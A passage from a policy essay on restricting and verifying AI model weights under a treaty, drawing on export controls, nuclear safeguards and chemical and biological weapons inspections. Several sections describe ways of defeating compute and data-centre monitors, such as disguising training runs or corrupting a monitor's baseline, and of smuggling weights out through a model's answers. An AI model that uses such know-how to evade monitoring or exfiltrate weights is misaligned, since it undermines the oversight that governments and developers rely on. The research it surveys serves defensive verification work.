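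The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, which is not surprising given how long earlier revisions took. In the meantime, China has a procedure that a company goes through before it publishes, which the American rule lacked. If the government later decided that some models were too dangerous to release, it could stop granting licences automatically, though the announcement includes no plan to do so.

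### The Wassenaar precedent

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the obvious international model for a list of controlled weights. It is a group of 42 states, founded in 1996, that agree on common lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The lists cover software and technology as well as equipment. Members decide by consensus, and each applies the lists through its own licensing laws. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each member decides for itself whether to grant or refuse a particular licence.

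Open weights would probably fall outside Wassenaar's control lists even if members added AI models to them. Its general notes exempt software and technology "in the public domain", defined as available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright alone does not count as such a restriction. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, published under a permissive licence, would seem to meet that definition easily. Kimi K2's licence has commercial conditions, so its status is more open to argument.

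All three systems are therefore lenient about publication. This suits export control, because a licensing office can do nothing about a file that foreigners already have. A restriction treaty would instead have to treat first publication as the event that matters most. Its drafters would have to remove an exemption that ordinary software developers and scientists depend on, or write an exception to it for certain weights, because adding a line to Wassenaar's lists would not be enough.

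China is also not a member of Wassenaar, so even a perfect definition agreed by its members would not bind any of the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. Russia is a member, and Western officials have blamed it for blocking updates since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several allies have responded by adopting matching national controls on items such as quantum computers without waiting for consensus.

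Wassenaar's controls on "intrusion software" had a reasonable aim but flawed wording. In 2013 members added technology for hacking tools to the control lists, after reports that repressive governments were buying spyware. Security researchers protested that the wording also covered the information they exchange to repair flaws, and members agreed a correction in December 2017. A definition of "weights with dangerous cyber capabilities" would run into the same problem, because the same model can find flaws for both attackers and defenders. The Chinese draft already lists AI-assisted vulnerability discovery as a restricted technology and AI-driven generation of malicious code as a prohibited one. A strong general-purpose model can do both, so companies will depend heavily on the technical criteria to know which list applies to their models.

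### A compute threshold loses its meaning

Both national texts use 10²⁶ operations, and a fixed number like this becomes outdated quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same ability a year later with about a sixth of the compute. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ after t years. The table compares this with a slower, threefold yearly improvement.

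| Years later | Operations needed at sixfold a year | Operations needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

At the sixfold rate, the compute requirement halves about every four and a half months. In a little over two and a half years, it would fall below 10²⁴, the level above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. The estimate is an average, and efficiency may improve faster for some abilities than for others. But even at the threefold rate, the threshold would be nine times too high after two years.

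Some of the strongest models already fall below the compute threshold. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If the American rule had stayed in force, its compute test would not have covered them, although they were the kind of closed model it was meant to protect. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' compute have typically been too high, so outsiders might have assumed that the rule covered models it did not.

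Negotiators could lower the compute threshold each year, but the treaty would then cover many more companies and eventually university laboratories, because a training run of 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations costs about a thirty-sixth as much as one of 10²⁶ on the same hardware. It would also cover older models that used the same compute less efficiently and pose no threat.

Export-control lists usually loosen over time. Wassenaar's limit on computers rose from 0.75 to 29 "weighted teraflops", a measure of calculating speed, between 2005 and 2017, because once-exotic machines became ordinary. The Chinese ministry's spokesperson likewise promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. This makes sense for a government protecting a technological lead, since it gains nothing by guarding what everyone has. But a model that can help make a biological weapon does not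 become safer when a better one appears. If negotiators copied export controls, the treaty's limits would loosen over time, when preventing misuse would require tightening them to keep covering that level of ability as it became cheaper.

### How fast negotiators could change the definition

A single government needs months to revise a list. Duan, Lu and colleagues (段, 鲁, 2024) recount in *因时而变* that China published a draft revision of its technology catalogue at the end of 2022 and the final version on 21 December 2023. That revision cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134 and narrowed some proposed entries after comments from industry. The next revision took about six months, from January to July 2025. If the AI list takes six months to a year, the final version will arrive between April and October 2027. At the sixfold rate, its compute threshold will by then be too high by a factor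 of 2.4 to 6.

The 2025 revision dealt with an easier subject than AI. Its draft, *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》调整内容*, defines one controlled battery material partly by a density of at least 2.58 grams per cubic centimetre under a stated pressure and a capacity of at least 160 milliampere-hours per gram. A laboratory can measure both properties, and the results will be much the same a year later. By contrast, two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the control points for some of the AI entries had kept changing since the first draft a few months earlier, to follow developments in the industry.

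International lists take even longer to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection, and a simplified procedure for changing them without renegotiating the whole treaty. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, from a family of chemicals that was not on the schedules. The parties agreed in November 2019 to add such agents, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Over 27 months, sixfold annual gains would compound to more than fiftyfold.

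The convention could wait to list Novichok because it bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical appears in its schedules. Novichok was therefore illegal all along. The Biological Weapons Convention similarly bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A treaty on weights could likewise prohibit the transfer of any model for harmful purposes. That might work for a private sale, where there is a buyer whose intentions can be examined. It would not work for publication, because a developer who posts a file for everyone gives it to hospitals and criminals at once and can truthfully say that it intends no harm.

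A more promising remedy is to state the purpose in the treaty and let a technical body set the thresholds. The European Union's AI Act does something like this, though it imposes safety duties on developers and does not restrict weights. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can change that figure without a new act of parliament and can also designate models below it. EU members accept this because they already give the Commission many similar powers. Under a treaty, rival governments would have to let an international committee decide which of their own companies' products it could restrict. Many would insist on a veto, which might leave the committee little faster than Wassenaar.

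Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, suggest using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. An outdated filter does less damage than an outdated ban. If the threshold is too low, some harmless models go through an unnecessary test, but their developers can still publish them. The threshold would still have to be lowered as methods improved, or dangerous models would fall below it and go untested.

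### Modified copies and students

Even if a treaty defines the original model well, it also has to deal with the models people make from it. The crudest approach is to list particular files by their digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. These reliably identify exact copies. But anyone can give a file a new fingerprint by changing one of its 2 trillion numbers, which leaves the model's behaviour practically the same. Storing the numbers at lower precision also changes the fingerprint, and people do that every day for innocent reasons.

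Drafters could instead cover every model derived from a listed one. This would include a version whose safeguards a criminal had removed, but also a hospital's version for reading X-rays. An exemption for small modifications could leave out dangerous models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, for example, generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That rule is a reasonable way to spare small businesses paperwork, but it would not work as a safety threshold, because removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that compute.

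Updates raise a similar question for the Chinese draft. Its controls exclude models that are already public, as Kimi K3 was when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The exclusion presumably does not cover abilities that nobody had published, so Kimi K3.1 Pro would need its own automatic licence. Otherwise, a company could publish a weak model and then improve it outside the rules.

Definitions based on descent do not cover distillation, because the student model need not contain any of the teacher's weights. The student can also have few parameters and use little training compute of its own. A treaty could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but the internet now contains so much AI-generated text that any model trained on web pages learns a little from every major model. If the treaty counted all such training, it would cover almost every new language model. Limiting the rule to deliberate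 distillation would require proof of how the developer obtained the data, and the accused company would hold most of the evidence. Both national texts also leave hosted access unrestricted, so a foreign company can lawfully receive the outputs it would need, subject to the supplier's terms of use.

Only a test of abilities would catch both fine-tuned copies and distilled students, but nobody could test every model. Hugging Face hosts millions of them, most adapted from others. Testers would have to concentrate on the first release of each new base model, fine-tune it themselves to see how dangerous a modified copy could become, and apply the verdict to all its descendants. That one decision would cover both the hospital and the criminal before either had the file. It would not cover a student that a developer trained privately on the outputs of a model whose weights were never released.

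## Checking compliance when the controlled object can be copied

Even if governments agreed on a list of restricted models, each would want evidence that the others were complying, since a state that gave up a powerful model while its rival secretly kept one might be worse off than with no treaty. Nuclear inspectors have supplied such evidence for decades, but their methods depend on physical properties of uranium and plutonium that computer files do not have.

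### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting and inspection system with which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state declares what material it has and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. The core of the work is a balance, much like a shopkeeper's stocktaking. For each part of a plant, over a given period,

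MUF = B + R − S − E

where B is the amount of material at the beginning, R is what came in, S is what went out and E is what is there at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If a plant begins with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships 150, it should have 470 left. If it has only 468, someone has to explain the other 2. They may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly off, or someone may have taken them.

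Accounting alone is too imprecise for the largest plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of half a percent is 40 kilograms, enough for several bombs. So inspectors also put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them, and run cameras where material would have to pass. They send samples to laboratories and wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles of highly enriched uranium can reveal work that a state did not declare.

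The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as planning amounts and calls them "significant quantities". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies quotes the agency's definition in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. It is roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out, with an allowance for losses in manufacture. In a July 2025 letter to Iran, the IAEA said it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. It bases such goals on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

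The IAEA reports that it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and made more than 3,000 checks in the field, at over 1,300 sites. This work depends entirely on access. In November 2025, five months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that the status of Iran's enriched uranium "needs urgently to be addressed" and urged Iran to let inspectors see it. The uranium was still a fixed amount of material, so inspectors who regained access could measure what remained and compare it with the last inventory.

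### Files do not balance

The same equation would not detect an undeclared copy of a model's weights. If a company declares three copies of a restricted model, receives none, sends none and has three at the end of the year, MUF is zero. MUF would also be zero if an engineer had made a fourth copy in March and taken it home, because the three declared copies would still be there.

Inspectors could not find a hidden copy of a model's weights by its physical traces, because it adds no measurable mass to the drive and gives off no radiation. Well-encrypted data also look like random numbers, so an inspector holding the right drive could not tell whether it contained a frontier model, a hospital's patient records or meaningless filler. The inspector could demand the key, but the owner might have legitimate reasons to refuse.

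A state that diverts 1 kilogram of highly enriched uranium must repeat the theft many times to have enough for a bomb, whereas a single copy of a model's weights is already a significant quantity. The file can be sent in half an hour and run almost at once, so a detection goal of one month would be far too slow.

Inspectors also cannot make up for a lapse in monitoring. If the cameras in a uranium store fail for a day, inspectors can measure the uranium again to see whether any is missing. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so if monitoring of a data centre fails for a day, nobody will know whether someone took a copy.

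Nuclear inspectors were able to check South Africa's disarmament after the fact. The country dismantled its six nuclear weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and admitted in 1993 that it had built them. IAEA inspectors used the operating records of its enrichment plant to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, then compared that with what the country still had. A government that deleted a model could not offer comparable proof, because inspectors could not tell from an erased drive whether copies remained on other drives.

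Biological weapons are a closer parallel because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small vial, which makes accounting for quantities of material almost meaningless. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of the two decades after signing it. Even that programme needed production plants and test sites, whereas a secret copy of a model needs only a storage drive.

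### Counting launchers and warheads

New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, avoided the problem of measuring nuclear material because it counted weapons instead. It came into force in February 2011 and limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers (Good Authority, *Good to Know*) and 1,550 deployed warheads. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers, gave each one a unique identifier, and notified each other when they moved them. Each could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile and their hosts opened its front so the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design.

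Satellites did much of the remaining monitoring, because missile silos and submarines are hard to hide. A country trying to cheat would have had to build a large object, move it and keep it somewhere, risking discovery at each step.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an arms-control group, Russia promised to respect the main limits but stopped fulfilling the verification provisions. In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin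 Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik has since reported that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but that falls well short of a new treaty.

The US compliance report for 2024, which the Federation of American Scientists discuss in *The Aftermath*, concluded that Russia "may have exceeded" the 1,550-warhead limit by a small number during parts of the year. After about four years without inspections, American officials could still put the likely excess at a few warheads, too few to change the military balance. Nobody could set a similar upper bound on the number of secret copies of a model, and the first copy would matter more than any later one.

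### Training is conspicuous and holding is not

The best time to check anything about a model is while its developer is training it. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, and 4 × 10¹⁴ is a realistic average in a large training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in both the American rule and the Chinese draft, lasting 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) therefore needs

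10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that an H100 needs about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and the rest of the server. At that rate, 29,000 chips would draw about 47 megawatts, enough for nearly 40,000 American homes.

Running the finished model takes far less hardware and power than training it. Two terabytes of weights fit in the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The operator would need a few more chips for working data, but training would still take roughly a thousand times as many. Those 25 chips would draw about 40 kilowatts, and a copy that nobody is running needs no chips or electricity.

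Facilities above about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable by satellite because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*. At 1,000 chips the chillers look like those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. A rival would therefore probably find a 29,000-chip site, although Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. They also estimate that tracing owners would leave about a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips unaccounted for, enough for more than thirty training runs on 29,000 chips each.

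Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites, if the country cooperated. Parshall examined clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. One of these draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 homes, and few businesses use power so steadily. In British Columbia, the electricity company looked for cannabis growers stealing similar amounts of power and cut the annual theft by more than 80%. But a cluster connected behind a factory's meter would not stand out, so inspectors would have to visit. Parshall finds that in many scenarios this would take some 30,000 inspections a year in one country, about as many as the American workplace-safety agency makes and ten times the number of field checks the IAEA makes worldwide.

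These methods can find chips but not identify the model running on them. A company that lawfully owned 32 chips could load a forbidden model in place of a permitted one, and its electricity use would hardly change. The 16-chip exemption, which was designed with training in mind, also allows up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. That is enough to run a model with 2 trillion parameters at half a byte each, though not at one byte each, and some developers already publish weights at about half a byte per parameter.

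Training itself is becoming harder to detect. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could produce the same ability in 100 days with about 4,800 chips after one year and 800 after two. Satellites do not reliably find sites that small. If efficiency only triples each year, the developer would need about 9,600 chips after one year, which is roughly the smallest site that satellites reliably find.

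### What inspectors could observe in a data centre

Three long reports on how governments might verify an AI agreement all concentrate on chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing is what its operator says it is and checking that there is no undeclared computing. It proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. A government would use several in case a cheat defeated one.

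| Layer | What it observes | What it could confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and models a chip processes | The chip did only the declared work | Basic versions exist, but states could not yet rely on them against each other |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The traffic matches the declared work | Suitable devices and methods of analysis still need development |
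| Power meters and other sensors | Physical signs of activity, alongside repeats of sample computations | Declared work accounts for all the computing | Partly tested in laboratories |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Almost any breach, if an insider reports it | Little preparation needed |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what employees say | Almost any breach, if people lie badly | Little preparation needed |
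| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer systems | Hidden sites or false declarations | Already in use, but hard for others to check |

Baker and colleagues limit their plan to uses that involve thousands of chips over several months. That limit is sensible for training and for services with millions of users, but it leaves out someone who runs a stolen model on 25 chips.

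Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start with locating the chips. Inspectors could already visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras, if governments let them in. Later, the time a chip takes to answer signals from servers at known locations might show roughly where it is. Because only a few companies make the chips, Scher and Thiergart would track them from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests a cheaper first step, a live video tour of the data centre directed by an auditor, and rates this as a relatively established technique.

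Another of Scher and Thiergart's ideas, proposed as a check on training, would also help protect weights. Inspectors would let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but give each group only a slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the chips to join a larger training run. At 10 megabits per second, a thief would also need about 18 days to copy out 2 terabytes, compared with 27 minutes on the 10-gigabit line.

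*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes the most ambitious scheme. A data centre would record cryptographic commitments, short codes that commit it to one record of the data it processed without revealing that data. Rival governments would jointly build and guard a second, neutral data centre, where they could later check the real data against the codes and the treaty's rules. If the scheme worked, it would confirm what the first data centre had computed without exposing the operator's secrets.

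Estimates of preparation time differ a good deal. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside chips would take several years because companies would have to make enough new chips to replace the old ones. Scher and Thiergart expect that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor for existing chips in under two years, but that most other mechanisms need years of research. Baker and colleagues say that confidence in the technical layers depends on substantial research progress, and they expect that states could get around those layers until then.

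Part of the difference is that building a device takes less time than establishing trust in it. An engineer can make a network tap quickly, but the American government would want to know that a Chinese tap did nothing else, and the Chinese government would want to know the same about an American one. Harack and colleagues allow for this in their overall judgement that rules on data-centre computing are unverifiable today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. No government appears to have begun an effort on that scale.

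### Tests in 2026

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) have since tested some of this on an Nvidia H200 chip. They measured the electric current entering the chip, and a program trained on the recordings could tell AI training from other work with 97% accuracy. The program was less accurate against some attempts at disguise that it had not seen before.

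In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reversed the approach. Its monitor was trained only on permitted work and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in any of five ways. It also caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden within permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

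That is an impressive result for a clamp around a cable, but monitoring a data centre would be much harder. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 3,300 an hour across 29,000 chips, so a real system would have to combine the readings somehow. The false alarm rate is also very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm. The test model had 168 million parameters, about one twelve-thousandth of the 2 trillion discussed here. Kimpson also found that if the operator corrupts the initial recording of permitted work, the monitor can miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

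A single power meter for the whole building would be simpler to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training, a cycle repeated about once a second in which thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results. Their method detected at least 96% of runs the operator had not tried to hide. Over a full day, it still detected at least 87% of runs hidden with the best disguise they tried. Small experiments suggested that this disguise would roughly double or triple the computing needed, or increase it even more. However, all the power data was simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

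Fewer researchers have worked on stopping weights from leaving a data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway that would record a code for everything entering or leaving one, so an auditor could later demand to see chosen pieces. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. If a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor checks k at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks, an auditor would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand.

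Those odds are good for catching a data centre that spends a noticeable share of its time on forbidden work, but they are much worse for catching a theft, which happens once. If the theft affected only one record in 50,000, the same 3,200 checks would have about a 6% chance of finding it, and the auditor would need about 150,000 checks to reach 95%. A computer could perhaps do that many, but each check means repeating a computation in a secure place.

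*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) examines the related danger that someone controlling a server might hide pieces of the weights in a model's ordinary answers. The proposed defence recomputes the answers and looks for differences that normal variation between machines cannot explain. Tests on open-weight models of 3 to 30 billion parameters showed that it could give strong protection at little extra cost. Like the gateway, it protects only copies on servers that someone is already watching.

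### Which promises could anyone check?

A treaty could include several promises about weights, some of them much easier for other governments to check than others. The table lists the easiest first.

| Promise | Evidence of a breach | Prospects for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish certain weights | The files, available for download | Good already |
| To declare where large numbers of chips are | Sales records, inspections, satellite images, electricity use | Good at declared sites and fair for large hidden ones |
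| Not to carry out large training runs | Activity inside known data centres, or a hidden site | Partial now, and perhaps good within five years |
| Not to transfer weights secretly | Unexplained traffic from a monitored site, or an informer | Poor, and almost nil outside monitored sites |
| Not to hold certain weights | An informer, or visible use of the model | Very poor |

A ban on publication is easy to check because a developer who wants people to use its model has to tell them where to find it. Any foreign government can then download the file and test it without entering a data centre. The main difficulty is an anonymous leak, where it may be obvious which model has appeared but not who released it. A treaty would have to settle whether a government is responsible when thieves publish a model it had promised to keep private.

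But because nobody can recall published weights, the discovery comes too late to prevent the harm. Checking could only support penalties, which might discourage the next release.

To verify a ban on holding weights, inspectors would have to establish that no prohibited copy exists anywhere. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is cheating. If an inspection would detect 90% of breaches, as it might for a huge training site, a clean result would lower that estimate to about 9%. If it would detect only 5% of hidden copies, a clean result would lower the estimate only to about 49%, so the government would learn almost nothing.

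Harack and colleagues reach the same conclusion about cyberweapons, which are also software. They consider robust agreements about creating cyberweapons infeasible because states can develop and stockpile them in secret.

A secret copy is most likely to come to light through people, because a programme to use a stolen model needs engineers and managers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower schemes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. Such schemes are fairly promising for a data centre with hundreds of staff, but not for two intelligence officers with an encrypted drive.

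A treaty could instead limit large-scale use, which does need thousands of chips. This might satisfy a government worried about a rival's economy or army, because a model running on only 25 chips cannot do the work of millions of people. It would do little for a government worried about biological weapons, since someone seeking help with a virus may need only a few hundred good answers.

The remaining option is to guard the weights from the beginning. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep them inside a data centre and monitoring the data centre closely, which is about the nearest equivalent to a sealed uranium store. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are similarly hopeful that outsiders could verify and audit limits on the development and deployment of frontier models. For weights, monitoring would have to start before training.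 Inspectors who arrived a week after a model was finished would have to take the developer's word that no copy had left, as they would for every closed model in use today.

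## Trade secrets, military secrets and inspection

If monitoring began before training, foreign inspectors would be inside a developer's buildings when there was most to learn there. An inspector who can confirm what a model is may also learn how to build it, or even leave with a copy. Inspection could therefore spread the knowledge and weights that a restriction treaty is meant to contain, so companies and governments both have good reasons to resist it.

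### What an inspector could carry away

To confirm that a file is the model its owner declared, an inspector can read the file, run it, or review its training records. Reading it requires access to the weights. Running it produces answers, which a rival could use to train its own model, a technique called distillation. The training records describe the data, the methods and the architecture, which is the arrangement of the network's layers and connections.

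The methods may be the hardest of these to protect, because an engineer could easily remember the number of layers, the mixture of training data or a trick that keeps a long training run stable. Weights are easier to guard, since nobody can memorise 2 terabytes of numbers and guards can search an inspector for a drive. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer that learned everything a rival had discovered in the past year could reach the same ability with about a sixth of the computing power. By comparison, a nuclear inspector learns far less about making a bomb from weighing a canister of plutonium.

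Governments also have secrets to protect. An intelligence agency may fine-tune a model on classified documents, and its queries to the model reveal what it is worried about. Harack and colleagues assume that future treaties might have to cover even these uses, and call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

Companies and governments also want to hide the weak points of the site itself, such as which employees can open the weight files and how the internal network connects to the outside. These details have no commercial value, but a thief would need them to steal the weights later. A confidentiality agreement may reassure a company that can sue over a breach, but it will not reassure a government that suspects the inspectors of working for a rival's intelligence service. There is a precedent for that suspicion.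 In January 1999, American newspapers reported, citing officials, that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

How much inspection a government will accept depends partly on how dangerous it thinks a technology is. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements, and predicts that governments will tolerate more intrusive checks on AI if they see it as more dangerous. The biological and chemical treaties show that the level of inspection governments accept can differ greatly even between industries that have a good deal in common.

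### The biological protocol of 2001

From 1995, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a legally binding protocol to add inspections to the treaty. States would have declared certain laboratories and factories and opened them to visits. The chairman, Tibor Tóth, reduced a 343-page draft full of disputed passages to a 218-page compromise. On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley announced that the United States could not support the text "even with changes".

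Commercial secrecy was one of several objections to the draft protocol in Mahley's speech (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Inspectors visiting a factory might learn its capacity, which indicates the size of the market and the likely profit, or see how the company arranges its equipment to save money. The draft allowed companies to conceal this information, but Mahley said they would have to do so all the time, could never be sure that inspectors had not inferred what was hidden, and might look guilty for hiding it. A competitor or hostile government could then make an accusation that the company could refute only by revealing the secret.

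Mahley made a similar complaint about military secrets. The United States had the largest declared biological defence programme of any country in the talks, so it had the most to expose. Some of that work was very sensitive. Six weeks after the speech, *The New York Times* revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat.

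But Mahley's main argument was that the visits would not catch cheats. Almost any sizeable biology laboratory can do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors would have seen a small sample of a nearly arbitrary list, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. American officials had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information.

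The two objections reinforced each other. American drug companies had grown wary of foreign inspectors after a badly handled Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994, and they pressed for limits on what inspectors could see. Those limits weakened the inspections, which gave officials another reason to doubt that the protocol would work. The same could easily happen with an AI treaty, with each concession to secrecy making the remaining checks seem less worthwhile.

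People still disagree about whether the United States blocked a workable agreement. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, reported that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol, and that its internal review had found 37 problems with the text. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, said that the Clinton administration would have embraced the protocol. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a huge mistake. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argued that the talks would have reached an impasse anyway, because some participants had wanted to weaken the convention all along.

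Mahley's speech offers some support for Ward's view. In the last week of talks, one delegation asked to remove the references to commercial secrets from the text because they concerned "only a few advanced countries". Others wanted members to dissolve their separate export controls once the protocol was in force. Most governments in an AI negotiation would likewise have no frontier developer to protect, so they would risk little by agreeing to terms that exposed other countries' secrets.

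After the American announcement, the delegations could not even agree on a report of their work, because they disagreed about whether it should blame the United States. The convention still had no independent inspection body in November 2026 (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

### How inspectors got into chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, allows inspections of private industry. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague make routine visits to plants that handle listed chemicals, and any member state can also request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects.

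The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out rules for challenge inspections that are meant to leave little time to hide anything. The inspected government gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. It can dispute the boundary of the site, but it must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival. Meanwhile, the inspectors can log, film and search vehicles leaving the site.

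Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a number of buildings they choose at random. It can also restrict sample analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

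The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows inspectors to ask only for what they need and forbids them to record anything else they happen to see. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the organisation, but the organisation accepts no liability if one of them leaks something.

Routine inspections are now an ordinary part of business. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* counts about 350 British organisations that supply information each year. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first five years, and none appears to have done so since, so nobody knows how well managed access would work at a site whose operators had something to hide.

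Managed access works only if the secret is separate from what inspectors need to examine. A chemist can test a drum for nerve agent without learning how the factory makes pesticide so cheaply. If inspectors needed to examine a model, covering the computers or logging them off would hide the evidence. The 108-hour timetable would also be too slow, because a 10-gigabit line could transfer a 2-terabyte model out about 240 times in that period. Inspectors would have to monitor the network cables instead of vehicles, starting as soon as the host received notice.

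### The chemical industry's reasons for agreeing

Chemical companies had not always been so helpful. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, part of the industry had lobbied successfully against American ratification of the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons. The industry's attitude changed during the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced companies that military work could ruin their reputations.

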